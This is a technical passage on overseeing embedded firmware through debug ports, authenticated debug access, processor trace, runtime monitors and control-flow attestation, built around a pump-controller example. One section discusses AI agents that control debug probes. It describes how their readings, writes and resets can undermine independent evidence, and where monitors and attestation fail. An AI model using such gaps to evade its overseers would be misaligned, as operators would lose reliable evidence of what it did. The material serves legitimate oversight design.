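Pin values rarely show why the firmware did something, so chip makers used the JTAG wires to reach further circuits that control the processor. RISC-V's *Debug Module (DM) (non-ISA extension)* specifies such circuits for an open family of processor designs. A debugger, the program on the engineer's computer, sets a bit that requests a halt. The processor must stop in less than a second and typically stops within a few clock cycles. The debugger can then read or change the registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, and find the address of the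 next instruction. It sends a resume request to set the processor running again.

An engineer can set a breakpoint at a particular instruction, and the processor halts when it reaches it. Stepping runs one instruction, or one line of source code, and then halts the processor again. The RISC-V specification requires a way to debug from the first instruction after a reset, which helps when firmware fails before it can send any message. If the engineer halts the pump controller several times and always finds it in the same loop, waiting for a signal from a disconnected sensor, that may well explain why a stop command had no effect.

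Besides JTAG, a debugger can connect through Serial Wire Debug, a two-wire alternative from Arm, which designs the processors in many embedded chips. Nexus, a debugging standard that works largely across manufacturers, can use the JTAG wires and adds a faster port for continuous records of the instructions a processor executes.

Access to memory gives an overseer far more data than the single number the pump controller reports, but it still doesn't reveal a stuck relay. The overseer can confirm that the firmware acted on the stop command by checking that the stored speed is 0 and the output is off. These values are the same whether or not the relay has opened.

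### Why a halt can be dangerous

Halting a processor stops its control loop, but not necessarily the machine it controls. If an engineer halts the controller while the pump is filling the tank, the output to the relay can stay on. A stop command that arrives during the halt has no effect, because the firmware isn't running. If the water has already reached its normal height, the engineer has 100 seconds before the tank overflows. A forgotten breakpoint could cause the same overflow when nobody is at the keyboard.

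Stopping the processor can be worse when it controls a motor by PWM. *Monitor Mode Debugging*, from the debugging equipment maker SEGGER, gives the example of a motor whose signal needs frequent adjustment to keep the motor stable and safe. On some chips the PWM circuits stop with the processor, which SEGGER says can leave the motor control in an undefined or even dangerous state. *Halt Mode Debugging vs. Monitor Mode Debugging*, from the chip maker Microchip, contains much the same warning.

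Even a brief halt can disturb a fast control loop. On the older ARM7 and ARM9 processors, a debugger normally has to stop the program to read memory, and SEGGER's *Using DCC for memory access* reports that halting and restarting typically takes several milliseconds. A three-millisecond halt would take up almost a third of a 10-millisecond control cycle.

Newer chips offer less disruptive methods. RISC-V's optional Quick Access command halts the processor, runs a few instructions to fetch a value, and then lets the processor continue. The interruption lasts a hundred clock cycles or fewer, which is at most a microsecond on a 100-megahertz processor. Many systems can tolerate this even if they can't tolerate a longer halt. Another option, System Bus Access, reads memory without involving the processor, but the value may be out of date because the processor can hold a newer copy in its cache.

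Arm's Cortex-M processors, which are common in small devices, also allow reads while the program runs. SEGGER's *Memory accesses* describes the effect on the program's timing as practically nil, but Microchip's *Arm® Implementations* mentions a minor impact because the debug circuits and the program share the route to memory. A debugger can repeat these reads and graph a variable. SEGGER's *UM08028 J-Scope*, the manual for a free program that does so, says the firmware needs no preparation for this kind of sampling. A faster method, Real-Time Transfer (RTT), requires extra code in the firmware.

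Sampling memory has the same blind spot as sampling pins, and it can also produce combinations of values that never existed at the same time. Suppose the debugger reads the relay output just before the firmware handles a stop command, and the stored speed just after. It records the output as on and the speed as 0, which looks like a firmware fault. A boundary scan avoids this by capturing all the pins at once. With memory reads, the overseer should repeat the reading before raising an alarm.

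Breakpoints need another approach, called monitor mode. When the program reaches a breakpoint, the processor runs a small routine, the monitor handler, that communicates with the debugger. More urgent tasks can still interrupt this routine, so a motor can keep running while the engineer examines the rest of the program. The firmware's developer has to include the handler and give it a lower priority than the motor control. *Cortex-M Debug Monitor*, from the Zephyr Project, describes a ready-made handler included in the project's open-source operating system.

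An overseer should check that the handler is there, because SEGGER's equipment automatically falls back to an ordinary halt if it can't find the handler. This is convenient for a developer with a board on the desk, but on a working pump, an engineer who expects the control loop to keep running would stop it instead.

### Open ports and locked ports

The same wires that let an overseer read a device usually let anyone connected to them change it. Through an open port, a person can copy the maker's firmware, read secret keys, replace the program or switch an output on. A probe, the adapter that links a computer to the port, also provides a route to the pump around the gateway. Qin and colleagues assumed that no such route existed when they proved that no request can bypass their governance layer.

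Makers often disable or lock the debug port before they ship a product. The RISC-V specification mentions a fuse that permanently disables the debug circuits after manufacture, and an access key as an alternative. While a key-protected port is locked, nearly all of its registers read as 0 and writes have no effect. The bit that shows whether the user has authenticated stays readable, so an auditor can tell a locked device from an idle one. Permanently disabling the port protects better against intruders, but then even the maker can't use it to find out why, for example, a pump flooded a building.

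Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022) describes a way to open a debug port only to authorised users. The computer requesting access contacts a trusted component in the device, which replies with a challenge, ideally a random number that it uses only once. The computer uses a private key to sign its request together with this number, and sends certificates that link the key to an authority the device already trusts. The device checks the signature and certificates before granting access. Because the number changes each time, replaying a recording of an earlier reply does not open the port.

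Certificates can limit access to one device, one family of devices or one stage in a product's life. They can also limit what the user may do. The device represents permissions as a row of bits and combines them as follows:

granted = (requested AND certificates AND chip mask) OR (fixed values AND NOT chip mask)

Suppose a chip has three permissions, in the order read memory, halt the processor, write memory. A technician requests all three, 111. The certificates allow only reading and halting, 110. The maker doesn't want anyone to halt this pump controller, so it sets the chip mask to 101, which takes the halting permission out of the user's control, and fixes that permission at 0. The result is 100, so the technician can read memory but can't halt the processor or write to memory.

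Read-only access would suit an overseer very well, but under the standard the chip maker decides what the bits mean, so such access is possible only if the chip's designers separated reading from writing. On a device in its secured state, a full power cycle should lock the port again, so one approval needn't be permanent.

Arm's *An introduction to PSA Authenticated Debug Access Control* attributes the slow adoption of earlier schemes for authenticated debug access to a lack of standardisation. An open-source version now exists, documented in Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)*, but a device already in service may have only an open port or a permanently closed one.

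The standard's main limitation for AI agents is that it assumes the computer running the debugger can be trusted. Arm also treats the device as trusted and considers only attacks on the link between the two. Software may choose the permissions and credentials without a person's involvement. The device can therefore verify that a request carries a valid signature, but it can't distinguish a technician's request from one made by an agent with access to the technician's key.

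### Who holds the probe

On 10 September 2026, SEGGER and Embedder, a company whose AI agent writes firmware, announced that the agent could use SEGGER's probes. Embedder's founder, Bob Wei, described this as "giving Embedder direct control of SEGGER's J-Link and J-Trace probes" (SEGGER, 2026). The agent flashes its firmware onto the device, sets breakpoints, inspects registers and memory, and follows the program's live output. If something fails, it continues debugging on the device until the code runs correctly. Wei argued that the main bottleneck was shifting from writing firmware to verifying it on real hardware, and said the companies were working towards agents that could develop complete systems autonomously.

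The technical guide, SEGGER's *Using J-Link with Embedder*, describes closer supervision. The agent displays the operations it plans to perform, and users should review any that change the device before approving them. The guide names one development board as the tested set-up and describes joint validation as ongoing. It also warns that trace functions may need separate integration, although the announcement includes J-Trace, SEGGER's trace probe. Neither document gives figures on how often the agent finds the real fault or how often users reject a proposed operation.

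Other agents can use the same equipment. SEGGER's *AI-assisted Embedded Development* lists custom agents as compatible through its standard interfaces, including a command-line tool that can program a chip, write to its memory and control execution. The review step the guide describes is part of Embedder's software, so a developer who connects a different agent has to make sure it has an equivalent step. Agentic HIL withholds raw debugger commands by default.

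Access to a device's debug port should help an agent write better firmware. But if the agent controls the probe, the readings are not an independent source of information about the device, because the agent can change almost everything that leads to them. It chooses which values to read and when, and it can write to the memory it later inspects. It also summarises the results for the user.

An agent can cause these problems without meaning to deceive anyone. While testing a theory, it might write 0 directly into the pump's speed variable, read it back later and conclude that the firmware had handled the stop command. It might also reset the chip and destroy the evidence of a fault. SEGGER's guide tells users to explicitly request a connection without a reset when they need to preserve the device's current state.

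Some of the probe's data is more trustworthy than the rest. RTT messages are the weakest because, like a serial console, they carry only what the agent's own firmware sends. A variable in memory is somewhat better because the debugger reads it directly, but the firmware still determines its value. The debugger also needs a memory map to find the variable, which the build process stores in the program file. If the agent flashes one version of the firmware and keeps the map from another, the debugger may read the wrong address and show a plausible number. The state of an input pin is stronger evidence because an electrical signal from outside the chip sets it.

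An overseer can recover some independence by keeping the raw exchange between the debugger and the chip. In the Embedder arrangement, a program called the J-Link GDB Server translates the debugger's commands into operations on the chip. If a log of those commands and replies is stored where the agent can't edit it, an investigator can establish whether the firmware or the agent set the speed variable to 0. But the log covers only what the agent chose to read, so it has no value for the relay output if the agent never read it.

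To choose which values to read, the overseer needs separate access to the port. Sharing the agent's probe is awkward because SEGGER's instructions require that no other application be using the connection. The overseer can instead connect after the agent has finished, preferably without resetting the chip, and compare the relay output with the agent's report. This shows the output's state when the overseer connects, but not while the agent was working.

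## Tracing the instructions a processor executes

Memory reads through a debug port show the pump controller's state only at single moments, so the overseer has to guess what the firmware did in between. Many processors also contain circuits that remove much of this guesswork by producing a processor trace, a compressed record of the instructions the processor executes. A decoder, usually a program on another machine, can use the trace to rebuild the firmware's control flow, which is the order in which its instructions ran, including which way it went at each branch. The trace circuits work alongside the processor, so the firmware needs no extra code and keeps its normal timing.

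### From branches back to a path

Most instructions run in the order they are stored in memory, so a trace only needs to record the points where that order could change. The most common of these points is a conditional branch, an instruction that jumps elsewhere in the program if some condition holds and otherwise lets the next instruction run.

Suppose the pump firmware repeats a loop of 40 instructions with three conditional branches. The first jumps ahead if no command has arrived, the second if the requested speed is not 0, and the third if no status report is due. In one pass, a stop command arrives and no report is due. The firmware takes only the third jump, so the trace circuits record 0, 0, 1. The decoder has the program image, an exact copy of the machine code on the chip. It starts from a known address, follows the instructions to the first branch, reads a 0, and continues with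 the next instruction. It does the same at the second branch, then reads a 1 at the third and follows the jump. The three bits replace up to 40 addresses of 32 bits each, or 1,280 bits.

Some jumps need more than one bit. When a function ends, the firmware returns to whichever part of the program called it, and the program image alone doesn't show which part that was. For an indirect branch like this, the trace generally has to contain the destination address, or at least the bits that differ from the last address sent. The circuits also send a full address from time to time, so a decoder can start in the middle of a recording or resume after a gap.

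Arm's trace circuits are part of CoreSight, its family of debug and trace components. *Online Analysis of Debug Trace Data for Embedded Systems*, by Decker, Dreyer and colleagues, describes the three most important messages from one Arm processor, the Cortex-A9. "Atom" packets give the outcomes of branches, "branch address" packets give the destinations of indirect branches and interruptions, and "I-Sync" packets periodically give the current address. Atoms can also include the number of clock cycles since the last count, which lets an engineer check timing. Only some processors offer such exact timing, because it takes up a lot of the trace link's capacity, according to *Hardware-based Runtime Verification with Embedded Tracing Units and Stream Processing*, by Convent, Hungerecker and colleagues.

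RISC-V has two trace standards, E-Trace and N-Trace. Both take the same signals from the processor but compress and package them differently. N-Trace, ratified in November 2024, uses the Nexus message format. *Efficient Trace for RISC-V* (Laghi, Manoni and colleagues, 2025) describes adding an E-Trace circuit to a processor system for small drones. The circuit stores up to 31 branch outcomes and sends a packet when the store is full, so that no outcome is lost. It used 9.2 percent of the processor subsystem's resources. Compared with recording every instruction in full, it reduced the data by 95.1 percent on average, and by 85.2 to 99.8 percent in individual tests. The average is about 1.6 bits per instruction if each instruction has 32 bits. The group was still developing the decoder needed to interpret the packets.

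### How much data a trace produces

Even at 3 bits per instruction, a processor that executes a billion instructions a second produces 3 gigabits of trace a second. Convent and colleagues give the example of an Arm recorder with a 4-gigabyte (32-gigabit) buffer, which fills in 3.2 seconds at a recording speed of 10 gigabits a second.

A pump controller would be slower, running perhaps 100 million instructions a second. At 3 bits per instruction, the same buffer would hold about 107 seconds of trace, just longer than the 100 seconds the tank takes to overflow. The buffer would still contain the stop command if an investigator stopped the recording promptly, but not if they arrived ten minutes later. Some chips also store a small amount of trace data in their own memory, which an engineer can read through the debug port without a special recorder. A 2-kilobyte buffer of this kind holds roughly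 5,500 instructions at 3 bits each, or 55 microseconds of the controller's execution.

The link that carries trace data off the chip is another bottleneck. According to *DiaSys* (Wagner, 2019), it carries orders of magnitude less data than the circuits could collect, an "observability gap" that limits developers to observing short periods or parts of the chip. When a program branches faster than the link can carry the outcomes, the small buffers in front of the link overflow. The trace then contains a message marking the overflow, but not the missing branches.

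The number of trace bits per instruction depends heavily on the program. In *CTTE*, Weiss and Schulz (2026) describe an encoder, the circuit that compresses the trace, and they have published its design. The encoder can produce either RISC-V trace format. Weiss and Schulz ran four programs on the same processor, with the same encoder and settings, and measured the trace in bits per executed instruction.

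| Program | Bits per instruction, no optional compression | Bits per instruction, all optional compression | Predictable branches | Indirect branches, share of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 0.66 | 0.21 | 97.5% | 0% |
| CoreMark, a processor benchmark | 0.86 | 0.73 | 92.2% | 0.6% |
| SQLite, a database | 2.08 | 1.78 | 87.3% | 2.9% |
| Pointer chasing, where data determine the jumps | 4.63 | 4.90 | 73.3% | 8.1% |

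With all compression switched on, the trace took between 0.21 and 4.90 bits per instruction. Conditional branches made up 12 to 16 percent of the instructions in all four programs, so counting them is a poor way to estimate trace size. Unpredictable indirect branches matter far more, because the encoder must send an address for each one. An idle Linux system produced about 3 bits per instruction, since it spends nearly all its instructions on the idle loop, timer interrupts and switching between tasks. A device that is only waiting for an agent's next command may therefore still produce a lot of trace data per instruction.

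Compression can also make the trace larger, as it did for pointer chasing. With one feature, the encoder and decoder predict each branch by the same rule, so the encoder only has to send corrections. This works well when most predictions are right, but the encoder has to send a message for each wrong one. In a separate comparison of trace formats using the same recorded runs, E-Trace needed about a quarter as many bits as N-Trace for the simple loop and practically the same number for pointer chasing.

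An overseer can save buffer space by tracing only one program. With two Linux programs running, a 1-megabyte buffer held 96,384 instructions from the program of interest. After Weiss and Schulz set the encoder to ignore the other program, the buffer held 192,768.

Weiss and Schulz also simulated what happens when the link is too slow. A link with 15 percent more capacity than the encoder needed on average lost no instructions. A link with 10 percent more lost about 16 percent of them, because the data come in bursts. They recommend a capacity of roughly 1.2 times the average for this kind of program.

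In tests at 30 settings, the encoder never lost instructions without sending an error message. But the number of messages was a poor measure of how much was lost. The encoder sent 276 when 55 percent of the instructions were missing and only 195 when 82 percent were missing. It is therefore safer for an overseer to treat any stretch with an error message as incomplete than to judge the trace by its error count. It is also safer to look for those messages in the decoded trace than to rely on the hardware's own counters for dropped data, which all stayed at zero on one overloaded system.

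The decoder can also fail. The standard N-Trace decoder reconstructed 34,537 instructions before stopping soon after Linux first switched between programs. After Weiss and Schulz fixed the fault, it reconstructed 818,663 from the same recording.

### Checking the trace while the firmware runs

For a pump that runs for months, storing the whole trace is impractical. In 2018, Decker and colleagues described an alternative that processes the trace as it arrives and keeps only the results. They used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture. An ordinary processor is too slow for this task, but an FPGA can carry out many simple operations at once. If a processor runs at 2 gigahertz and every fifth instruction is a branch, the FPGA has to handle 400 million branches a second for each processor core. That figure is their design requirement,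 not a measured speed.

Before the firmware runs, software analyses the program image, builds a table of each branch's destination and marks the branches that matter to the overseer. During operation, the FPGA takes each branch outcome from the trace, looks up the destination and follows the path from there. It produces a timestamped event whenever the path passes a marked point. Convent and colleagues explain how to speed this up by splitting the trace at the full addresses, processing the pieces in parallel and putting the results back in order.

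A second part of the FPGA compares the events with rules written by an engineer. In one example from Decker and colleagues, a certain function must have run in the two seconds before another. In a second example, a function must take between 16 and 23 microseconds. For the pump, an engineer could require the firmware to reach the routine that switches off the relay within 10 milliseconds of receiving a stop command. If the firmware missed that deadline, an alarm could go off with nearly all of the 100 seconds left.

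Reconfiguring an FPGA can take hours, which would slow down anyone trying a new rule. Decker and colleagues therefore built general-purpose checking circuits that accept new rules in less than a second, and fitted 256 of them on one chip. Each new version of the firmware still needs a new branch table, so if an agent writes the firmware and flashes a board twenty times a day, the overseer would have to automate producing the table.

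Wagner moves part of the analysis onto the observed chip, so only the results need to cross the link. This reduced the traffic by several orders of magnitude in case studies, but the extra circuits made a system with eight small processor cores 23 percent larger. Designers have to plan such circuits before the chip is made, whereas an FPGA can be attached to any device with a working trace port.

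### What counters in the software cost

Developers often record a program's path without trace hardware by having the compiler add instructions that increase a counter each time the program reaches a certain point. In *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018) consider software observation more flexible, particularly for recording the context of an event, but note that hardware observation does not disturb the program.

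*Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (Weiss, Schulz and Wittner, 2026) reports how large the disturbance can be. In a test of SQLite on a 1.5-gigahertz Arm processor, the counters that the widely used tools gcc and gcov insert made the code 62.5 percent larger and increased the run time by 147 percent. If the pump firmware needed 5 of the 10 milliseconds in its control cycle, the same increase would bring it to 12.35 milliseconds. It would then miss every deadline, which would be worse than the fault the engineer was looking for.

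Weiss and colleagues call these numbers indicative, since they come from one program on one processor with one compiler configuration. They add that counters add almost no overhead in some programs. They mainly argue that nobody can tell in advance how much the counters will change the timing, so a test with counters is weak evidence about the firmware's timing without them.

They also measured their own method, which combines trace with small changes to the source code. It increased code size by 1.3 percent and run time by 15.6 percent. Tracing an unmodified program adds no instructions, so these increases come from the code changes, which keep the compiler from removing certain branches. The comparison doesn't include the price of the trace equipment.

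Weiss, Schulz and Wittner have a commercial interest in the result. Weiss and Schulz work for Accemic Technologies, which sells trace analysis, offers the encoder under a commercial licence and has applied for a patent on the low-overhead method. Wittner works for Razorcat, whose test software the paper also presents. Weiss also co-wrote the papers by Decker, Convent and Sánchez, so people with a stake in trace have produced much of the public research on it. The figures from Laghi and colleagues, at the University of Bologna, are an exception. The SQLite result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the measurement on firmware with real deadlines.

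Counters have the practical advantage of working on devices without trace connections. For a full trace, the manufacturer has to provide pins and leave access to them open. Weiss and colleagues warn that adding these late in a project is expensive and sometimes impossible, and it is hardly practical for a pump already installed in somebody's basement.

### Values and vanished branches

A record of branches contains no data values. The pump firmware may run the same instructions to set the speed to 40 percent as to set it to 90 percent, in which case the traces would be identical.

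Some trace circuits can also record the values a program reads from or writes to memory. Weiss and Schulz's encoder does this, but one recorded value can take more bits than a long run of predictable branches. The overseer therefore has to choose a few memory addresses in advance and may well choose the wrong ones. Convent and colleagues instead add a small amount of code that sends selected values into the trace, which brings back some of the disturbance that tracing was supposed to avoid.

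The compiler can remove decisions from the trace too. To make a program faster, it may replace a branch with an instruction that chooses between two values, a change called if-conversion. A line of source code that sets b to 42 if a is 0 can become either of these:

| | With a branch | After if-conversion |
|---|---|---|
| First instruction | Compare a with 0 | Compare a with 0 |
| Second instruction | If they differ, jump past the next instruction | Choose 42 if they were equal, otherwise the old value of b |
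| Third instruction | Set b to 42 | Store the chosen value in b |
| Trace if a is 0 | 0 (jump not taken) | No entry |
| Trace if a is 5 | 1 (jump taken) | No entry |

After if-conversion, the processor runs the same three instructions in both cases. *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* (Weiss and Schulz, 2026) warns that this is easy to misread. The rebuilt path shows that the instruction that could have set b to 42 ran, but not which value it selected.

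The second branch in the pump loop could disappear in the same way if the code behind it only sets the speed to 0. The trace would then record 0, 1 for the pass it had recorded as 0, 0, 1. A command for 40 percent would produce the same two bits, so the overseer could no longer tell from the trace whether the firmware had acted on a stop command.

Compilers can also merge two conditions into one. Suppose a pump may start only if a "tank full" flag and an "emergency stop" flag are both 0. The compiler can combine the flags into a single number and test once whether it is 0. If the pump is blocked from starting, the trace shows that it was blocked but not which flag was responsible. Weiss and Schulz produced both effects with a current compiler and published its output, so other engineers can check these examples without buying anything.

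Developers can ask the compiler to optimise less, but then they have to ship slower firmware or test a different version from the one they ship. They can also switch off if-conversion, but a later stage of the compiler may still produce instructions without branches, so someone has to inspect the finished machine code. Or they can use the Accemic method, which adds protected branches. Weiss and Schulz demonstrated it on a real chip, recovering both conditions of one merged decision and taking an average of 22 clock cycles per evaluation. They do not generalise from that single decision.

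An agent that builds the firmware usually chooses the compiler settings too. If it raises the optimisation level to make the code fit into memory, it may unintentionally remove branches the overseer relied on. The overseer should lock those settings in the build system and check that each new version still contains those branches.

The decoder needs the image that matches the flashed firmware, just as a debugger needs the matching memory map. Weiss and Schulz recommend checking the match by comparing build identifiers or cryptographic hashes, not file names. On a test bench, the overseer can take the image directly from the flashing step. A device in the field may have to supply signed evidence of what it is running.

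### A separate monitor that holds back outputs

*Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the processor's trace on separate hardware, because an intruder who controls a device's software can also falsify the logs it writes. The design is meant to counter cyberattacks, but the same separation would help with an agent that writes firmware, since the agent's code would not produce the evidence used to check it.

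The design includes an observed processor with trace circuits and a physically separate monitoring engine that the processor can neither inspect nor change. The engine uses the trace to rebuild the execution path and compares it with a model of the paths that the original program allows. Signs of trouble include a jump to a forbidden address, steps in the wrong order, too many repetitions of a loop, and a function that returns to a place that didn't call it.

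The third part is a buffer on the processor's output. It holds each output for a limited time while the engine checks the instructions that led to it. If the engine raises no alarm in that time, the buffer releases the output; otherwise, it blocks the output from affecting anything outside the device. An ordinary monitor would raise the alarm only after the command had reached the motor.

A delay of 10 milliseconds is trivial for the tank, since the water rises only 0.05 millimetres in that time. A motor that needs a new signal every millisecond probably couldn't tolerate it. A buffer that only blocks outputs could, like a crashed gateway, hold back the signal that stops the pump, so here it should send "off" instead.

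Sachenbacher and colleagues call their work preliminary. They have built parts of the system but not yet fully integrated them, and they illustrate it with an invented login service, without measuring detection rates or delays. Weiss, who holds patents on the arrangement with the buffer, is again a co-author. They acknowledge that the trace can have gaps or come from wrongly configured circuits, and that interrupts and heavily optimised code can make it difficult to match the trace to the program. Continuous checking takes a lot of capacity, so they want ordinary software monitoring to decide when the hardware should look more closely. This would make the hardware check less independent, because it would start only if the software monitoring detected something.

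The engine builds its model of allowed paths from the program, so when an agent writes the firmware, the model includes any faulty paths the agent wrote. If the agent forgot to switch off the relay after a stop command, the engine raises no alarm when the firmware leaves the relay on. To catch the mistake, someone other than the agent has to write a rule about what the firmware should do, such as the 10-millisecond rule for the relay.

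### The firmware's path and the agent's reasons

Trace is particularly useful when a device fails before it can report anything. While starting Linux on two new processor systems, Weiss and Schulz used it to find four kinds of fault that stopped the system before its console worked. In the Linutronix test lab, an agent could follow only the serial console when the kernel hung during start-up. A trace would also have shown it the last instructions executed before the hang.

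Weiss and Schulz expect agents to make this kind of evidence more important, because an agent can write and test firmware much faster than people can review it. They argue that the decision to accept the code should rest on measurements from an instrument the agent doesn't control. The principle is reasonable, but it comes from a company that makes such instruments, and their paper contains no experiment with an agent.

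A complete trace would show whether the firmware received the stop command at 14:02:10, entered the stop routine and reached the code that switches off the relay. With timing information, it would also show when each step happened. If the firmware did all this and the water kept rising, the investigator can check the output value, the relay and the wiring. If the firmware never entered the stop routine, the trace shows which code it ran instead.

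The trace doesn't record why the agent issued a command. If the agent had asked for full speed a few minutes earlier, it might have misread the water level, followed an operator's instruction or confused this pump with another one. In each case, the firmware receives the same command and runs the same instructions. To find the reason, the investigator has to match the command's time in the trace to the gateway's log and then read the agent's own records, despite their weaknesses.

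Running the model on the pump's own processor wouldn't solve this. A neural network performs largely the same multiplications and additions whatever its input, and its decision depends on the numbers involved. So a trace of its branches could look almost the same whether the model chose to fill the tank or to stop.

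## Proving which software a device is running

Suppose an agent has flashed new firmware onto a pump controller at a distant station. The gateway's log contains the hash of the file the agent sent, and the flashing tool reported success. But the agent may have picked the wrong build, the write may have failed partway, or somebody may have replaced the firmware since. If the maker has locked the debug port, the overseer can't check by reading the memory. Another way to check is remote attestation, in which the device sends a signed report from which a remote party can tell which software it holds.

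The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, defines three roles in its architecture for remote attestation, *RFC 9334*. The attester is the device, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. For the pump, the verifier could be a server run by the water company's safety staff. The relying party could be the gateway, which would pass on the agent's commands only if the latest check had succeeded.

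### Challenge, measurement, reply and comparison

The verifier first sends a challenge, a single-use random number like the one in Arm's scheme for unlocking debug ports. A protected part of the device then reads the program memory and computes

reply = MAC(key, challenge, program memory)

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that only someone with the secret key can compute. The device sends this value as its reply. The verifier has the same key and a copy of the approved firmware, so it can compute the expected reply and compare the two. Changing a single bit of the firmware changes the value, and a recorded reply fails because the challenge is new each time. Some devices use a digital signature instead of a MAC.

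The firmware must not be able to read the key, or the wrong firmware could compute the reply expected from the right one. Early schemes had no key and relied on how long the device took to answer. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) notes that timing the answer requires a connection with a predictable delay, such as a cable. Newer schemes protect the key with hardware. Many Arm chips have TrustZone-M, which divides the memory and peripherals into a secure and a non-secure side. Ordinary firmware runs on the non-secure side and can't read the secure one. An overseer should let the agent flash only the non-secure side, because an agent that can also replace the measuring code could fake the measurement.

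A measurement describes the memory only at the moment of the check. If an agent loads a test build on Tuesday and restores the approved one on Wednesday, checks on Monday and Thursday will both pass. *ERASMUS* (2017) narrows this gap by having the device measure itself on a schedule. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) proposes extra hardware that records the latest change to the program memory. The device then attests to that 32-byte record, so the verifier can tell whether anything has changed since the previous check.

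### Adding the path to the evidence

A correct measurement shows that the approved instructions are in memory, but not the order in which the processor ran them. A malformed message can overwrite a return address, which tells the processor where to continue after a function ends. The processor then jumps to the wrong part of the program, even though the code in memory hasn't changed.

Control-flow attestation also reports the path the program took. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced it with a program they had modified so that each branch passes through measuring code on the secure side. (A processor trace could supply the same information without modifying the program.) The measuring code keeps a hash chain, much like the one that protects Agentic HIL's log:

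H(i) = hash(H(i−1), N(i))

N(i) identifies the block of instructions the processor has just left. The last value in the chain is a fingerprint of the whole path, and the verifier looks it up in a table of allowed paths it computed in advance.

Loops would make that table enormous, because every extra pass through a loop would change the fingerprint. C-FLAT therefore treats each loop as a small separate program and reports each distinct path through it and how many times it was taken.

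Abera and colleagues tested this on an open-source syringe pump, a device that dispenses small amounts of fluid, with firmware of 13,000 instructions. The fingerprint was the same for every amount dispensed, but the loop count changed with the amount. In a later version of the test, 0.010 millilitres took 68 passes through the loop and 0.011 took 75. A verifier that knows the command can therefore check that the motor code ran the right number of times. This works only because the amount determines the number of passes. A pump speed that the firmware only stores may not appear in these measurements, just as it may not appear in a processor trace.

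### How the evidence grows

A full list of branches, like a stored processor trace, grows for as long as the program runs. C-FLAT's counts avoid this growth, but they need an entry for every distinct path through a loop. A loop with ten two-way decisions can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths.

*ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) counts how often each block of instructions ran instead of how often each path occurred. The ten decisions lead to 20 possible blocks, so 20 counters are enough. Counters alone don't record the order of events, so ENOLA adds two chained values, one for forward jumps and calls and one for function returns. The verifier then searches for a path that fits the counts and reproduces both values. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the size of the program, but Armanuzzaman and colleagues expect realistic firmware to need little backtracking. The search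 also runs on the verifier's computer, not on the pump.

Two of the benchmark programs used to test ENOLA each produced about four million control-flow events, one from 3 measured blocks and the other from 73. ENOLA's evidence took 32 bytes for the first and 592 for the second, which works out to 8 bytes per block plus 8 for the two chained values. Across the benchmark suite, the evidence averaged 397 bytes, compared with 21,009 for an earlier scheme called Blast. In the most extreme case, ENOLA needed 1,072 bytes and Blast needed 257,756.

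The effect on running time is much less predictable. ENOLA added 1.3 percent when the syringe pump moved the syringe, but 67.9 percent when it read in a new quantity, a short task dominated by a small loop. On the benchmark suite, the average increase was between 279 and 432 percent, depending on the compiler settings. If the tank's pump firmware needs 2 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle, increases of that size would raise this to between 7.6 and 10.6 milliseconds, and the firmware would miss its deadline at the upper end. A developer has to measure the program they plan to run before relying on ENOLA, because a small increase on one device is weak evidence of a small increase on another.

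ENOLA also needs a recent chip, because it computes the chained values with a built-in security instruction and keeps them in two reserved registers. Armanuzzaman and colleagues tested it on a prototyping board configured as an Arm Cortex-M85 processor running at 25 megahertz. ENOLA doesn't yet support multitasking operating systems, which rules out many controllers.

### What a verifier can learn from the evidence

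Most research on control-flow attestation has focused on how the device produces its evidence. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024; presented at WiSec 2025) examines what the verifier can do with that evidence and distinguishes three types.

| Evidence | What the device sends | What the verifier can learn about a bad path |
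|---|---|---|
| Hash-based | One or a few final hash values | That the path was not allowed |
| Verbatim | Every branch destination, in order | Which jump went wrong and where it led |
| Hybrid | Forward jumps in full, returns as one hash | Which forward jump went wrong, or that some return did |

A verifier can't compute a path from its hash. It could hash candidate paths until one matches, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of branches, and the table of allowed paths doesn't include bad ones. Hybrid evidence has the same weakness for returns. After a bad return, the verifier can no longer determine where the program went, so it can't interpret the jumps that follow. ENOLA also reduces all returns to one chained value, so it probably has the same limit.

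Caulfield and colleagues built a tool, SABRE, that uses verbatim logs to find the instruction that corrupted an address and then writes a patch. They planted memory faults in small benchmark programs for two kinds of chip. SABRE detected the bad path in 1 to 35 milliseconds and took about 1 to 20 seconds to find the instruction responsible. That is fast enough to help in the 100 seconds before the tank overflows, if the log arrives promptly. But the planted faults were of two common types, and SABRE may do worse on real ones.

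If verbatim logs are the most useful, the remaining problem is their size. Tyler and colleagues compress them in two ways, without losing any information. Addresses in a small program often begin with the same digits, so the device records the shared beginning once and then only the endings. The verifier also uses earlier logs to build a code that gives frequent values short symbols, and sends it to the device so the device doesn't have to build one. In the best cases, these steps together shortened logs by 90.1 percent, and by 99.7 percent when combined with an earlier method that replaces expected sequences of jumps with short labels.

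### Reporting a violation instead of a path

An overseer who only needs to know that something went wrong can manage with far less evidence. *RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) uses two checks that Arm builds into its Cortex-M85 and Cortex-M52 processors. In the first, the processor computes a short code from the return address and a secret key when a function starts, then checks the code before the function returns. The second verifies that a jump to a calculated address lands on an instruction the compiler has marked as a valid target.

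If either check fails, the processor stops the firmware. Code on the secure side saves the location of the fault and sets a bit in the device's attestation report. The bit shows the verifier that a violation occurred, and an investigator can retrieve the location, but nothing records the path that led there.

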